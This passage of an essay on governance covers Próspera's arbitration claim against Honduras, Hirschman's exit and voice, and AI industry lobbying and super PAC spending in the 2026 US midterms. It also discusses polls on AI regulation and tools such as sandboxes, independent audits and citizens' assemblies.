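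Even the lower figure is about $150 per Honduran. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to local courts first. In 2026 it also refused to consider Honduras's other objections separately from the main claim, according to Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything.

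Honduras now has a government friendlier to foreign investors. President Nasry Asfura signed the country back into the ICSID Convention on 6 March 2026, two years after Castro's government withdrew (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026). But Cruz reported in September that the special zones "remain legally void" (*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026). The same month, a government legal office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera asked for talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

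Próspera has meanwhile kept operating. *A Letter from Próspera ZEDE’s Technical Secretary Jorge Colindres* says private companies would take over some of Próspera's functions if it has lost its status as a government. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), a sympathetic account, says people can stay there under ordinary Honduran law. That would make Próspera more like a private housing estate than a new jurisdiction.

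### The people who stay

Hirschman was less enthusiastic about exit than many who borrow his terms. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the railways' financial losses. A country could have the same problem if its richest and best-educated citizens moved to private zones. Those who remained would have fewer effective allies and perhaps less tax revenue.

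Some people affected by a zone never choose it. Inside Climate News reported that Próspera's neighbours in Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred people, first thought it was just another hotel and later led a fight against it. The company says 40% of the village depends on the zone, and that it has provided running water, English classes and school transport. Both accounts can be true, because people can value the jobs and still want a say in who governs the land next door.

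Consent by moving to the zone also works only for harms that stay inside it. A patient who travels there for an experimental treatment can accept the risk, but an engineered virus could spread to a villager, or anyone else in the world, who never signed a residency agreement.

The American version of the idea is the "Freedom City". In 2023 Trump proposed a contest to build up to ten of them on federal land. Some supporters, including people connected with Próspera, want to exempt these cities from some federal approvals, such as those for drug trials and nuclear reactors. Residents would presumably still vote in federal elections, which gives the proposal a better democratic basis than a settlement at sea. But people living downwind of a city's reactor would bear some of the risk without having chosen to move to the city.

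Proponents often point to Shenzhen, where China tried market rules in one city before extending them. *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States*, from a16z, cites Shenzhen in support of contained experiments with new rules. Shenzhen is good evidence that such experiments can work, but the Chinese government kept the power to end its experiment. Próspera's investors claim that Honduras gave up that power for 50 years.

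If no statute covers a decision, somebody still makes it. An AI company's executives decide whether to release a model, and investors can press them to release it sooner. When the government is the customer, procurement officials can set the limits in a contract, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but usually only shareholders or a board can remove a chief executive. Customers can switch to another supplier, which limits a company's power over them but does little for people who aren't its customers.

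### What the money bought

AI companies also try to influence the legislatures. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million on all subjects. The disclosures list the bills each company lobbied on, but companies don't have to state which side they took, so the totals don't show how much they spent trying to weaken rules.

Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his a16z co-founder, Ben Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president,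 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has backing from the AI industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

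The table shows some of the races in which the networks spent money. The South Carolina figure includes spending by an allied group that supports data centres.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Annie Andrews |
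| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint | None listed | Sam Forstag |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz | $0.86 million for Scott Singer | Jared Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts | Pete Ricketts |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat is therefore weak evidence of a victory for opponents of regulation. In South Carolina, Andrews made the industry's spending an argument against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

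Democrats did well nationally, and most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so the results don't show that voters wanted AI safety laws. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping some Democrats. But voters worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on how companies should test frontier models.

A group's overall win rate is also misleading. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by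 the morning after the election.

The donors may have gained influence even where they lost elections. A gift to a candidate who was going to win anyway may earn some gratitude, and other legislators may avoid a fight with a group that could spend millions against them. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. The next Congress's votes on AI will be a better test of what the donors got. Both sides also spent money on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), and the states have written most existing AI laws.

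### What voters say they want

Polls measure opinion on regulation more directly, though the answers depend on how the question is worded. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is better than most because it includes a trade-off. But "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade, and some people may have been thinking mainly about data security.

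In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked instead whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 58% answered not far enough and 21% too far. The question did not mention any downside to regulation. Both organisations surveyed thousands of adults from randomly recruited panels, so the majorities are probably real, though they predate the incidents of 2026.

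This is good evidence that support for AI regulation extends beyond a few activists, but it doesn't show that any given rule works. People who told Gallup they wanted safety rules were not judging whether Colorado's duty of care would reduce discrimination, or whether a 30-day review would find a dangerous fault. A legislature can learn from a poll what the public cares about, but it needs trials and inspections to find out which rules help.

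In its pleading, Próspera misuses a poll in another way. It claims that opposition to the zones was never popular because only 3% of Castro's voters called it a principal reason for their vote, but people often oppose a policy without making it their main reason for choosing a president.

### Control without detailed statutes

One way legislatures can keep control of a technology without writing every detail into law is to set an expiry date. The expiry date on Section 702 strengthened critics of surveillance, but one on an AI safety law would strengthen the companies, whose duties would end if Congress could not agree on a renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit government powers and exemptions for companies better than they suit protections for the public, for which a mandatory review may be safer.

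Regulatory sandboxes let a legislature try looser rules on a small scale. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or change federal rules for two years. With renewals, a waiver could last ten years. A two-year trial with published results could show whether a rule is worth keeping, but a ten-year waiver comes close to repealing the rule for the company that holds it, while rivals without one must still obey. Congress could reduce the risks by allowing fewer renewals, offering every company the same terms and excluding tests that endanger people outside the trial.

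Independent audits leave the technical work to specialists, but companies often choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to report their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Auditing an AI developer is harder than measuring factory pollution, but Congress could have AI auditors assigned and paid in the same way.

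Citizens' assemblies bring in people whom neither companies nor campaigners chose. Organisers pick members at random, usually so that they resemble the population, and give them time to question experts. Belgium convened 60 people in 2024 to discuss the EU's approach to AI. An assembly could sensibly consider how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, which is partly a question of values. It would be less useful for judging a test of a model's hacking abilities.

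Organisers can still influence the result through their choice of experts and questions, and governments may ignore the advice. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had more effect than most. Its 99 randomly chosen members recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, but the ban ended only after parliament called a referendum and 66% of voters approved the change.
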